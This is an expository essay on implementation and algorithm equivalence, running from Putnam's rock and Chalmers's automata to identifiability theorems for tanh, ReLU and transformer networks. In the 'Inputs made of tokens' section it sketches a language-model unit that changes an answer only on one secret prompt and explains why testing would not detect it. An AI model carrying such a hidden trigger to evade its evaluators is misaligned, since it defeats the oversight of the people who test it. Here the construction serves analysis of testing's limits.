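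Pylyshyn also warned against inferring a mechanism from behaviour in a narrow setting. He imagined a box that emits electrical pulses, in which a double pulse comes before a single one except after a certain longer signal. The box is sending English words in Morse code, where these signals stand for i, e and c, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". Given French or German words, the same box would stop following the pattern. Someone could therefore model its usual output perfectly and learn almost nothing about how it works.

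Pylyshyn thought that psychologists studying mental images had mistaken an effect of people's knowledge for a property of the mind's fixed machinery. In experiments by Stephen Kosslyn, people memorised a map and then took longer to shift their attention between places that were further apart on the imagined map. Most researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in space. Pylyshyn's group asked people to imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another, and the effect of distance disappeared. He concluded that the original timings reflected what people know about scanning a real map.

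### Putnam's rock

Buller's definition pairs the states of one procedure with those of another, but it doesn't limit how complicated the pairing may be. Hilary Putnam's argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988) shows why such a limit matters. He claimed that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, implements every finite-state automaton that takes no inputs. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state. Chalmers sets out Putnam's argument in detail and then answers it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

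Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and someone observes a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from outside keeps altering the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. Let s1 be the set of conditions it passes through in the first minute, s2 the set in the second minute, and so on up to s7. Let a be "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and b be "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same construction works for any automaton without inputs and any length of time.

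Putnam was arguing against computational functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to implement the right automaton. If a rock implements every automaton, then on this view the rock has a mind. The argument would also make it trivial to say that two systems run the same algorithm, at least for algorithms without inputs, because every system would run all of them.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion less formally. He suggested that a wall contains so much molecular movement that some pattern in it must have the same structure as a word-processing program. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, notes that one could reasonably ask Searle to show that this pattern exists. Putnam does so in his argument by constructing the pattern.

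One could object that a and b are artificial because each combines unrelated conditions of the rock. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. Sprevak adds that ordinary computers also have states of this kind, since one computational state may consist of various electrical signals in different components.

### Clocks, dials and input memories

Chalmers objected that Putnam's match between the rock and the automaton holds only for one run, in the surroundings that the rock happened to have. He argued that to implement an automaton that goes from state a to state b, a system must be such that if it were in a, however it got there, it would go to b. If the morning had been slightly warmer, the rock might have gone from a into some condition that belongs to neither a nor b.

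The match must also cover states the system never visits. An automaton may have a rule that takes C to D even though a run starting at A never reaches C. Putnam's mapping gives C no physical counterpart, so the rock matches only a trace of the automaton, the list of states on a single run.

These demands rule out Putnam's construction, but Chalmers found an easy way to meet them. The system only needs a clock, which is any part that reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose the automaton's rules are A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. Each cell of this table is a physical state of the system, labelled with the automaton state it counts as:

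| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

Each time the clock advances, the system moves one cell to the right, and each move obeys the automaton's rules. All four automaton states appear somewhere, including C and D, which a run with the dial at 1 never reaches. As long as the clock never runs out, every column has a successor, and a rock with a suitable clock and dial attached implements every inputless automaton after all.

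Chalmers concluded that inputless automata are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one successor, so the starting state fixes the whole sequence. To implement an automaton with inputs, a system must match it for every pairing of a state with an input. Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, gives the example of a simple lift controller with four states (door open or closed, on the first or second floor) and four buttons. A system implements the controller only if it would respond correctly in all 16 combinations, including any that never arise.

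Putnam accepted that a rock cannot implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, because it lacks the right ones, but he claimed that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. If so, strong equivalence would add nothing to weak equivalence. Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping again covers only the inputs that actually arrive, but he also found that the claim is true of systems that have a dial and keep a record of their inputs.

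His example involves two machines that output 0 for every input. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the input is a prime number, then outputs 0 either way. They are weakly equivalent on every possible input, but few people would say that they run the same algorithm.

Suppose the idle machine now has a dial and an input memory, which goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. We can match each recorded sequence to the state that the primality tester would have reached after those inputs. When another input arrives, the record grows by one entry, and the longer record matches the tester's next state. The dial covers any states that the tester cannot reach from its starting state. The match then holds for every state and every input, so the idle machine implements the primality tester. Chalmers found this very counterintuitive but accepted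 that it followed from the definition.

For example, a machine might track whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s but always output 0. A tape that records the inputs can be mapped onto this machine's states. A tape reading 1, 0, 1 counts as "even", and if another 1 arrives, the tape reads 1, 0, 1, 1 and counts as "odd". The tape does no counting, because whoever wrote the mapping did it all in advance.

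The same reasoning suggests that a giant lookup table implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Such a table stores an output for every possible series of inputs in a branching tree. The philosopher Ned Block (1981) discussed it as a challenge to behavioural tests of intelligence. Any real tree is finite. Chalmers noted that whether it implements the automaton depends on whether the match is allowed to fail at the tree's outer edge, and he wondered whether the same problem arises for a person, whose lifetime is also finite. The match is complete for input sequences that fit in the tree and fails for longer ones, so the answer depends on the domain.

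### States with parts

Chalmers's solution requires states to have internal structure. A combinatorial-state automaton has states made up of parts, and a rule for each part that determines its next value from the previous values of the parts and the current input. To implement the automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each part, and the rules must hold for every combination of the parts' values. Ten parts with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations, and a short run visits only a few of them.

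This requirement rules out the input-memory construction. Suppose a system has three regions, each with its own copy of the input record. One can write a mapping that works for the combinations of values that occur. But if the first region held its value from one run while the others held values from another, the next step would usually be wrong, because the first region's next value doesn't depend on the others. The system could avoid this if every region copied the contents of all three at each step, but it would then triple in size each time and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. No realistic system could do this, though Chalmers thought that even the logical possibility revealed a gap in his definition.

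The requirement matters even for the small XOR networks. No input makes both hidden units of the |a − b| network positive, so a test that only feeds inputs to the network would never include that case. The formula that the network appears to follow, (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), does have a rule for it, since OR gives "true" if both its parts are true. On Chalmers's definition, we need to know what the network would output if someone set both hidden units to 1 by hand. It would output 2, which matches the formula if any positive number counts as true, but not if only 1 does.

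Researchers who intervene on networks in this way face a version of Putnam's problem, because a sufficiently complicated mapping can match almost any network to any algorithm.

Chalmers's requirement that each part of the state have its own physical region also seems too strict for some ordinary computers. With virtual memory, a computer may move a stored value from one physical place to another, so no fixed region corresponds to that part of the state. Rescorla thinks scientific practice often doesn't settle whether a "memory location" in a model is physical or virtual, and that people can choose the reading that suits their purpose.

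Sprevak argues more generally that translating one kind of computer into another can lose part of its method, even when the input-output behaviour stays the same. Chalmers holds that other kinds of computer, including Turing machines, can be redescribed as combinatorial-state automata. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a head that reads and writes one square of a tape at a time. It keeps its data on the tape and its control instructions in the head, whereas the combinatorial version puts both into one long list of parts. A Turing machine at square 1 must also pass over every square in between to read square 15,000, but in a combinatorial automaton any part can depend directly on any other.

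One could add labels and rules to restore these features, but Sprevak argues that other kinds of computer would need different and incompatible additions. He also thinks that Chalmers's account does not block the triviality arguments. Miłkowski, in *Beyond Formal Structure*, also finds Chalmers's model too limited and argues that a theory of implementation must include causal structure that abstract models of computation leave out.

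### Restrictions based on content and information

Another approach is to limit which mappings count. On the semantic account, which Shagrir defended with his three-level gates, a rock whose states represent nothing computes nothing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan for this view was "no computation without representation". The idle machine with an input memory is a harder case because its record represents its past inputs. A defender of the semantic account would have to explain why the record doesn't also represent the progress of a primality test.

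Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini (2024) proposed an information-based restriction called the robust mapping account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T + 1, T + 2 and T + 3. If T and T + 2 count as 0, and T + 1 and T + 3 count as 1, the rock matches an automaton that alternates between 0 and 1.

Anderson and Piccinini require the system to have physical states for every value of every variable in the computation, and its physical transitions must match the computational ones. Their most distinctive condition is that each physical state must be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it counts as. The rock fails this condition because its temperature is more informative than the automaton's state. Someone who knows that the temperature is T + 2 knows that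 the automaton is at its second 0, but someone who knows only that the state is 0 can't tell which 0 it is.

The same condition seems to exclude clocks and input memories, because a clock reading shows how long the run has lasted and an input record contains the run's whole history. Applied one unit at a time, it also favours describing the textbook XOR network as counting. If the first hidden unit stands for "a OR b", the values 1 and 2 both count as true, but the value 2 also shows that the final output will be 0. If the unit stands for the number of 1s, each value has its own meaning and the problem disappears.

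However, a strict version might exclude too much. A trained network's internal values often differ slightly between inputs that a simple algorithm treats alike, and those differences may be enough to identify the input.

### A hundred axioms or twenty-one

Philosophers of language faced the same question about what speakers know. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans described a language with ten names and ten predicates, whose 100 sentences each join one name to one predicate. One theory of what they mean has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has 21: one for each name, one for each predicate, and a rule that a sentence is true if the thing named has the property that the predicate expresses. The two theories agree on every sentence, so they are extensionally equivalent.

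Evans held that a speaker could nevertheless embody one theory and not the other. Suppose a single state in the speaker explains their understanding of all ten sentences that contain a particular name. An injury that destroys that state would leave the speaker unable to understand any of the ten. A speaker with a separate state for each sentence could lose the ability to understand one and still understand the other nine.

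Learning also differs. Suppose a learner has seen the ten sentences with one particular name and the ten with one particular predicate, which makes 19 because one sentence has both. A learner who works word by word has now seen every word and can understand the other 81 sentences, while one who stores each sentence separately understands only the 19.

These differences are still differences in behaviour, but testing a competent speaker on the 100 sentences does not reveal them. They concern how the speaker's behaviour would change with new experience or damage. To compare two networks that agree on every sentence, researchers could similarly train each on one sentence with an eleventh name, or disable some of its units.

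Such tests can't conclusively establish the causal fact Evans was after, which is whether one state or ten lies behind the ten sentences. One injury might happen to destroy ten separate states, and a learner who had stored whole sentences might still work out a new one by comparing them. Martin Davies (1987) later required the causal structure of a speaker's ability to mirror the way the theory derives its results. This is close to Chalmers's idea that a system's causal structure must mirror the formal structure of a computation.

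Evans was answering a doubt that W. V. Quine had already raised. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), Quine considered grammars that are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they generate exactly the same sentences. As a toy example, one grammar could build the strings a, aa, aaa and so on by adding each new letter on the left, and another could build them by adding it on the right.

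Quine distinguished behaviour that merely fits a rule from behaviour the rule guides, and he thought a rule clearly guides people only when they can state it. Most English speakers cannot state the rules of English grammar, and if their behaviour fits one grammar, it also fits every other grammar that generates the same sentences. Quine therefore asked what it means to say that they unconsciously follow one of these grammars and not another.

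Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition thought this was a question about the speaker's mind that evidence could answer. In *Chomsky and Representational Realism*, Pylyshyn recalls that none of his colleagues doubted they were making empirical hypotheses about what was inside people's heads. Evans's tests make such a hypothesis easier to check, but they don't work for every pair of grammars. For example, the two toy grammars use the same single letter, so a speaker could not lose one word and keep the rest.

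Christopher Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, proposed a "level 1.5" between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. A description at this level states what information a system uses to compute its function. A speaker who uses the meanings of words differs at level 1.5 from one who uses a list of sentence meanings. But two speakers who both use word meanings are the same at this level, even if one looks up the name first and the other looks up the predicate first.

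Level 1.5 offers a way to group procedures by the information they draw on, even if their details differ. In Sun and Toneva's list-checking task, for example, sorting upwards and sorting downwards would belong together because both draw on the order of the numbers. But the grouping depends on how finely we divide the information, since "increasing order" and "decreasing order" could also count as different information.

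### Attempts to define an algorithm

Logicians and computer scientists have tried to define sameness of algorithm directly. Yiannis Moschovakis's *What Is an Algorithm?* (2001) proposes that algorithms are mathematical objects described by systems of recursive equations, and that machines and programs implement them. In the equations for the sorting method mergesort, a list with one item is already sorted, and a longer list is sorted by sorting each half and merging the results. These equations are enough to prove how many comparisons mergesort needs, without specifying how a computer stores the list. On this view, programs that differ only in such details implement the same algorithm.

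On this approach, whether two algorithms are the same depends on which operations the equations take as basic. For example, equations that use division with remainder describe a different algorithm from equations that use only subtraction. Moschovakis also proposed that the meaning of an English term is the algorithm for finding what it refers to. If so, whether two people mean the same thing is sometimes a question of whether two algorithms are the same.

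Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that no precise definition will capture what people ordinarily mean by "the same algorithm". They were responding to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for an equivalence relation on programs that would distinguish "the same algorithm" from "the same function". An equivalence relation divides things into groups, so if A is in the same group as B, and B is in the same group as C, then A must be in the same group as C.

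Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The modern version repeatedly replaces the larger number by its remainder on division by the smaller. The version closest to Euclid's text repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number in place of the remainder. Starting from 5 and 8, they hold these pairs of numbers:

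| Step | Division | Subtraction | Nearest multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 8 | 5, 8 | 5, 8 |
| 1 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | |
| 4 | | 1, 1 | |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The division and nearest-multiple versions share only their first and last pairs here. The subtraction version is slower, but a child who hasn't learned to divide could still carry it out. Most mathematicians would nevertheless call all three "the Euclidean algorithm". Describing them in more detail doesn't settle whether they are the same algorithm. On a Turing machine that writes each number as a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions can turn into the same program. Blass and colleagues refused to use such low-level programs as their standard because that would settle the question before anyone had discussed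 it.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich think that whether two algorithms are the same depends mainly on purpose. Suppose program Q computes g, program P computes f, and someone wants f(g(x)). They can run Q, store its whole output and then run P on it. Or they can start P and rerun Q each time P needs another character of that output, which saves memory but takes much longer. These are different algorithms if time or memory is short, though otherwise the difference may seem a detail. For a mathematician extending Euclid's method from whole numbers to polynomials, running time matters less than the underlying idea that each division leaves a remainder smaller, in some sense, than the divisor.

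Even for one person with one purpose, "is the same algorithm as" may not be an equivalence relation, because changes that each seem minor can add up to a different algorithm. Blass and colleagues describe sorting exam papers by dividing them into small piles, sorting each pile by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the piles in pairs. With 64 papers, one might use 16 piles of 4, and switching to piles of 8 or 2 looks like a minor change. But piles of 1 give pure mergesort, and a single pile of 64 gives pure insertion sort, which most people regard as a different algorithm.

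Quicksort, like mergesort, can be gradually turned into insertion sort. A common version of quicksort leaves short stretches of the list unsorted and finishes them with insertion sort. Gradually raising the maximum length of these stretches turns the whole method into insertion sort. If each small change preserves the algorithm and sameness is transitive, then mergesort, quicksort and insertion sort are all the same algorithm for a list of fixed length.

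One reply is that a precise relation doesn't have to match ordinary usage. Noson Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, defines algorithms as groups of essentially similar programs, but calls the choice of which programs to group "really a subjective decision". The options range from treating every program as its own algorithm to treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm, which would make strong equivalence the same as weak equivalence.

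Blass and colleagues also discuss a much stricter relation, behavioural equivalence, which requires two algorithms to have the same states, the same starting states and the same transitions. The definition is exact, but renaming a variable changes the set of states, so it treats programs that almost everyone would call the same as different.

The strict relation can be extended to programs that exchange messages with their surroundings. Within a single step, such a program may send several queries and receive replies, and the record of these replies is its history. Two programs may be able to reach different histories, so the definition of equivalence has to specify the domain of histories on which they must agree. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) considers two natural choices, the histories that both programs can reach and those that at least one can reach. It proves that both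 choices give the same equivalence relation, although the second appears to be a stricter test.

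## Theorems on what equal outputs imply and whether equality can be checked

Machines with equal outputs can take very different steps, as Chalmers's idle machine and primality tester do. Neural networks are more constrained, because each unit does the same simple kind of arithmetic. For some types of network, mathematicians have proved that two networks with equal outputs on every real-valued input must have the same weights, apart from a few rearrangements that leave the outputs unchanged. The units of the two networks then correspond one to one, so the networks are also strongly equivalent in Buller's sense. These theorems assume exact agreement on infinitely many inputs, which nobody can establish by testing inputs one at a time.

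### Rearrangements that leave the function unchanged

A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its function the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that definitions differ in which inputs the function must stay the same on, and adopts the strictest version, which covers the whole input domain.

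Reordering the hidden units is the simplest way to change a network without changing the function it computes. The textbook XOR network, ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1), computes the same function if its two hidden units swap places and each keeps its own weights.

In networks built from tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the network's function unchanged. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the unit 3 tanh(2x + 1) equals −3 tanh(−2x − 1). A layer of ten tanh units has 3,628,800 orderings and 1,024 choices of sign, so about 3.7 billion settings of its weights give the same function.

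ReLU units allow rescaling instead. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias (the constant it adds) by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. In the XOR network, ½ × ReLU(2a + 2b) can replace ReLU(a + b). On the input (1, 0), the unit would then output 2 instead of 1, but it would still be active on exactly the same inputs. Few people would call this a different algorithm.

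### Tanh networks

Hector Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for tanh networks with one hidden layer, reordering and sign flips are almost the only symmetries. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states the theorem for networks with one input and h hidden units:

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h x + c_h).

The exceptions are reducible networks, which meet at least one of these conditions:

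- some unit's outgoing weight a is 0
- some unit's incoming weight b is 0, so its output is constant
- two units have the same b and the same c
- one unit's b and c are the negatives of another's

In each case a smaller network would compute the same function. For example, 3 tanh(x) + 2 tanh(x) equals 5 tanh(x). Sussmann proved that a network is reducible exactly when some network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. If two irreducible networks give the same output for every real number, reordering units and flipping signs turns one into the other.

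A network with randomly drawn weights is almost never reducible, but Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may favour reducible networks because they are simple. The function a network computes constrains its weights much less if the network is reducible. For example, two tanh(x) units can produce 5 tanh(x) with outgoing weights of 3 and 2, or of 100 and −95.

Complex numbers help explain why the theorem holds. The function tanh(z) becomes infinite at z = ±πi/2, ±3πi/2 and so on. Each unit tanh(bx + c) therefore becomes infinite at a vertical row of points in the complex plane, with horizontal position −c/b and spacing π/|b|. The position and spacing determine b and c up to a shared change of sign. Rows from different units may partly overlap and cancel. But among units whose rows share a horizontal position, the one with the largest |b| has an infinite point closer to the real line than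 any point in the other rows, so no other unit can cancel it. One can read off that unit's weights, subtract the unit and repeat.

Charles Fefferman extended the result to networks with many layers. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, state the conditions under which it holds. All weights must be non-zero, and the biases within a layer must be non-zero and differ in absolute value. The ratio of a unit's weights to any two units in the next layer must not equal a fraction with a whole-number numerator and a whole-number denominator up to a certain limit. That limit is 100 times the square of the number of units in the next layer, or 10,000 for a layer of ten. Randomly drawn weights satisfy these conditions with probability 1.

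Under these conditions, two tanh networks that give the same outputs for all real inputs have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer, and the same weights, up to reordering units and flipping their signs. The proof again uses the points where the network's units become infinite. Near such a point in the first layer, the input to a second-layer unit grows without limit and takes infinitely many of the values at which tanh becomes infinite. The second layer's infinite points therefore crowd around those of the first layer, and the third layer's crowd around those of the second. Counting the levels of crowding gives the depth of the network, and the spacing of the points gives the weights.

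Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, removed nearly all of Fefferman's conditions. Their theorem covers tanh networks with any pattern of connections, as long as every unit contributes to the output and no group of units is redundant. They also show that the result depends on the choice of tanh. Let C(t) be a "clipped" ReLU, which equals t between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. Then

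C(t) = ½ C(2t) + ½ C(2t − 1)

for every t. One clipped unit therefore computes the same function as two, and applying the formula again gives three, four or any larger number. The outputs of a clipped network, even on every real input, do not determine how many units it has.

### Agreement on a small region

Tanh networks are analytic, meaning that near every input the output equals a power series, a polynomial with infinitely many terms whose coefficients come from the function's derivatives at that input. This property affects the choice of input domain.

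If two tanh networks agree for every x between 0 and 0.001, they agree on the whole real line. Their difference is 0 on that interval, so all its derivatives there are 0 too. Its power series around any point in the interval is therefore 0, which makes the difference 0 a little way beyond the interval, and repeating the argument covers the rest of the line. With several inputs, the same reasoning along straight lines shows that two networks agree everywhere if they agree on an open region, meaning one with some room in every direction around each point. By Sussmann's theorem, agreement on the interval therefore fixes the weights of an irreducible network up to order and sign.

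The argument needs exact equality, though. Adding 1 + tanh(50(x − 1.5)) to a network's output changes it by less than 10⁻²¹ everywhere between 0 and 1, but by almost 2 at x = 2. An ordinary computer, which stores about 16 significant digits, would normally show no difference on the interval.

Similar outputs do not guarantee similar weights either. Petersen and colleagues showed that some sequences of networks with at least three units in the first hidden layer have outputs that shrink towards 0 on every input while their weights grow without limit, however one rearranges the weights. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) cites this result.

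### ReLU networks

ReLU is not analytic, because it has a corner at 0. Take any ReLU network f with one input and add a unit to get

g(x) = f(x) + 100 × ReLU(x − 1).

The new unit outputs 0 for every x up to 1, so f and g agree exactly on the interval from 0 to 1. At x = 1.1 they differ by 10. Agreement on an open region therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest of the domain here, although it does for tanh networks.

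The folds in a ReLU network's output also provide information about its weights. The output is linear within each of many regions and folds along the boundaries between them, where some unit switches on or off. The textbook XOR network folds along the lines a + b = 0 and a + b = 1, and the |a − b| network folds along a = b. Testing inputs from the whole plane would reveal these folds and distinguish the networks.

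Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, recovered networks from their outputs. Their algorithm chooses inputs, looks for folds, where the output changes slope, and works out which unit caused each one. A first-layer unit folds along a straight line (a hyperplane in higher dimensions), whose position gives the unit's weights up to scale. The fold of a unit in a later layer bends where it crosses the folds of earlier units. The method worked on both trained and untrained networks.

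Rolnick and Kording's theorem requires the folds of every two units in neighbouring layers to cross somewhere, along with some technical conditions. Without enough crossings, one can't always tell which layer a fold came from. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, constructed a network whose folds cross often enough within a chosen bounded region. Their theorem covers architectures with one output and at least two units in each hidden layer, in which no layer is wider than the one before. For each such architecture and region, there is a network whose outputs on the region determine its weights up to reordering and rescaling, at least among networks of the same architecture that avoid certain degenerate cases.

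This result covers only some networks of each architecture. Others have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call hidden symmetries in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. One source is a pair of units in consecutive layers that are never active together. For example, let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x) be first-layer units and let r = ReLU(q − 2p) be a second-layer unit. When x is positive, r is 0, and when x is negative, p is 0. Changing the weight −2 to −3 or −50 therefore doesn't change the output for any real x.

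Grigsby and colleagues proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, the weights that produce networks without hidden symmetries form a set of positive volume. But the weights that produce networks with hidden symmetries also form a set of positive volume, whereas random weights almost never produce a reducible tanh network. In experiments with randomly initialised networks, the estimated probability of having no hidden symmetries fell towards 0 as depth increased, and rose towards 1 as width and input size increased together.

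In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) extended the positive result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. Each such architecture has an open set of identifiable networks, whose outputs on all real inputs determine their weights up to reordering and rescaling. It follows that the architecture's functional dimension, the largest number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function, is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. The two XOR networks' architecture has nine weights and biases and two hidden units, so its functional dimension is 7.

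Sussmann's theorem guarantees that a tanh network with no redundant units has no extra symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar found that this does not hold for all deep ReLU networks. There are open sets of weights for which removing any unit would change the function, but the weights can still be varied continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that functional dimension can differ even between networks that compute the same function. Small changes to the weights may then produce a wider range of new functions from one network than from the other, so the two could respond differently to further training. This resembles Evans's point that two speakers who understand the same 100 sentences may learn a new word differently.

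### Agreement on part of the domain or on a finite sample

Nobody can compare two networks at every point of the real plane, so Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres asked when agreement on a smaller set is enough. They give a condition, called P, under which two ReLU networks of the same architecture that agree on a set Ω of inputs must have equivalent weights, and so must agree on every other input too. The example with 100 × ReLU(x − 1) shows why some condition is necessary. This term is zero on the interval from 0 to 1 and starts to rise only after the fold at x = 1, so tests within the interval can't reveal what the network does beyond it.

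*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives conditions for local identifiability that can be tested for a particular network and a finite list of inputs. For example, a network with one hidden unit computes v × ReLU(wx + b) + c. Its output is c where the unit is off and vwx + vb + c where it is on. The outputs at two inputs where the unit is on determine vw and vb + c, and the output at a third where it is off determines c, so the three together fix the weights up to rescaling. If the unit is on for all three, a small increase in vb can be offset by an equal decrease in c, leaving all three outputs unchanged.

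In a larger network, the output is also linear in the products of weights along paths from input to output, as long as no unit switches on or off. The test checks whether the sample leaves any such trade-off by computing the rank of a matrix, a standard calculation. A positive result rules out only alternatives with nearby weights, because distant weights that activate different units might also match the sample.

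The XOR networks fail this test because four outputs cannot determine seven independent quantities. The textbook network and the |a − b| network agree on all four inputs, but reordering or rescaling hidden units cannot turn one into the other, because their slopes change along different lines.

### Transformers

Language models are usually transformers, which combine attention with layers of the kind discussed so far. An attention layer computes a "query" and a "key" from each token's vector, and the product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. The layer performs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

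Attention also has symmetries. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes one in which multiplying a head's query weights by any positive number and dividing its key weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. For example, a query value of 6 and a key value of 0.5 have a product of 3, and doubling the first while halving the second gives the same product. A similar exchange works between the weights that read information and those that write the result. Some transformers encode word order by rotating queries and keys, which rules out many of the more complicated exchanges but not the simple rescaling of queries and keys.

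Researchers sometimes rank heads by importance using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight. Rescaling shrinks the gradients for a head's query weights and enlarges those for its key weights, or the reverse. Two transformers can therefore compute the same function but give different rankings, which is the practical consequence the paper's title refers to.

Theorems that list every symmetry exist for parts of a transformer. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) gives the largest symmetry group for an attention layer with several heads. It leaves to future work the group for a whole transformer block, which also contains a ReLU network and a normalisation step. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) summarises more recent research that characterises the function-preserving changes to attention under assumptions about the architecture and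 the weights.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* studies what two models with the same behaviour must have in common inside. Under standard assumptions, an invertible affine transformation (a linear map plus a constant) takes one model's final-layer states to the other's. The reason is simple when the logits are equal. A model computes its logits by multiplying its final state h by a matrix U, so if a second model with state h′ and matrix U′ has the same logits, then Uh = U′h′. If the columns of U′ are linearly independent, we can solve for h′, which is a fixed linear function of h.

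This argument works one prompt at a time, so it applies even to models that agree only on a limited set of prompts. But it constrains only the last layer, so the two models could reach matching final states through quite different earlier steps.

### Inputs made of tokens

The theorems about agreement on an open region do not apply to a language model's actual inputs. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the possible prompts of a given length form a finite set of isolated points, which contains no open region. For example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 1,000 of them, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ full-length prompts, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. The same is true of digital images, whose pixels each take one of a limited number of shades.

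Agreement on some prompts therefore doesn't imply agreement on others. Suppose a model has 1,000 internal values, one for each position, each equal to 1 if the token there matches a particular secret prompt and 0 otherwise. The unit

ReLU(number of matches − 999)

outputs 1 on the secret prompt and 0 on every other prompt of that length. If the unit adds 100 to one of the logits, the model's answer changes on a single prompt out of 10 to the power 4,699. A tester who had already compared the altered and unaltered models on a trillion trillion prompts would almost certainly have seen no difference.

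A researcher could try to get an open region of inputs by feeding the model vectors that lie between those of real tokens. If two models with smooth components agreed on an open region of such vectors, they would agree on every prompt. But separately trained models usually represent the same token by different vectors, so the point halfway between "cat" and "dog" is a different input for each model. Two models can also agree on every prompt and still differ on these in-between vectors.

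### Whether a program can check equality

Testing every input is infeasible, so an algorithm would have to work out from the two networks' weights whether they ever disagree. For programs in general, no algorithm can decide whether any two compute the same function. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do.

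No program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. Given a program P and an input n, let Q be a program that ignores its own input, runs P on n and then outputs 0, and let Z be a program that always outputs 0. Q and Z compute the same function exactly when P stops on n. A program that could always decide equality could therefore decide whether any program stops on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

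A feedforward network passes information through a fixed series of layers and always stops after the same number of steps, so the argument doesn't apply to it. If the network has finitely many possible inputs, a computer could in principle try them all. For ReLU networks there is also a method that covers every real input. The inputs that produce a given pattern of on and off hidden units in the two networks form a region with flat sides, and both networks are linear within it. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising linear quantities within such regions, can determine whether the outputs ever differ there. Checking every pattern therefore determines whether the two networks compute the same function.

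There are too many patterns to check one by one. Two networks with 30 hidden units each together have 2^60 patterns, about a billion billion, and checking them at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that one linear program would be enough to verify a network if the units had no corners and each simply passed on its weighted sum.

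No known method can always check quickly whether two ReLU networks compute the same function, and there is good reason to think that none exists. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the problem is coNP-complete for two networks with the same number of hidden layers, when that number is two or more. If the networks differ, a single on/off pattern of the hidden units on which their outputs differ proves it, and a computer can check that proof quickly. There is no known form of proof that two networks are equal that is always short. The problem is also at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution, because for any formula one can build a ReLU network that outputs 0 on every input exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast method for comparing that network with one that always outputs 0 would therefore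 lead to fast solutions for a huge range of problems that computer scientists have failed to solve efficiently for decades.

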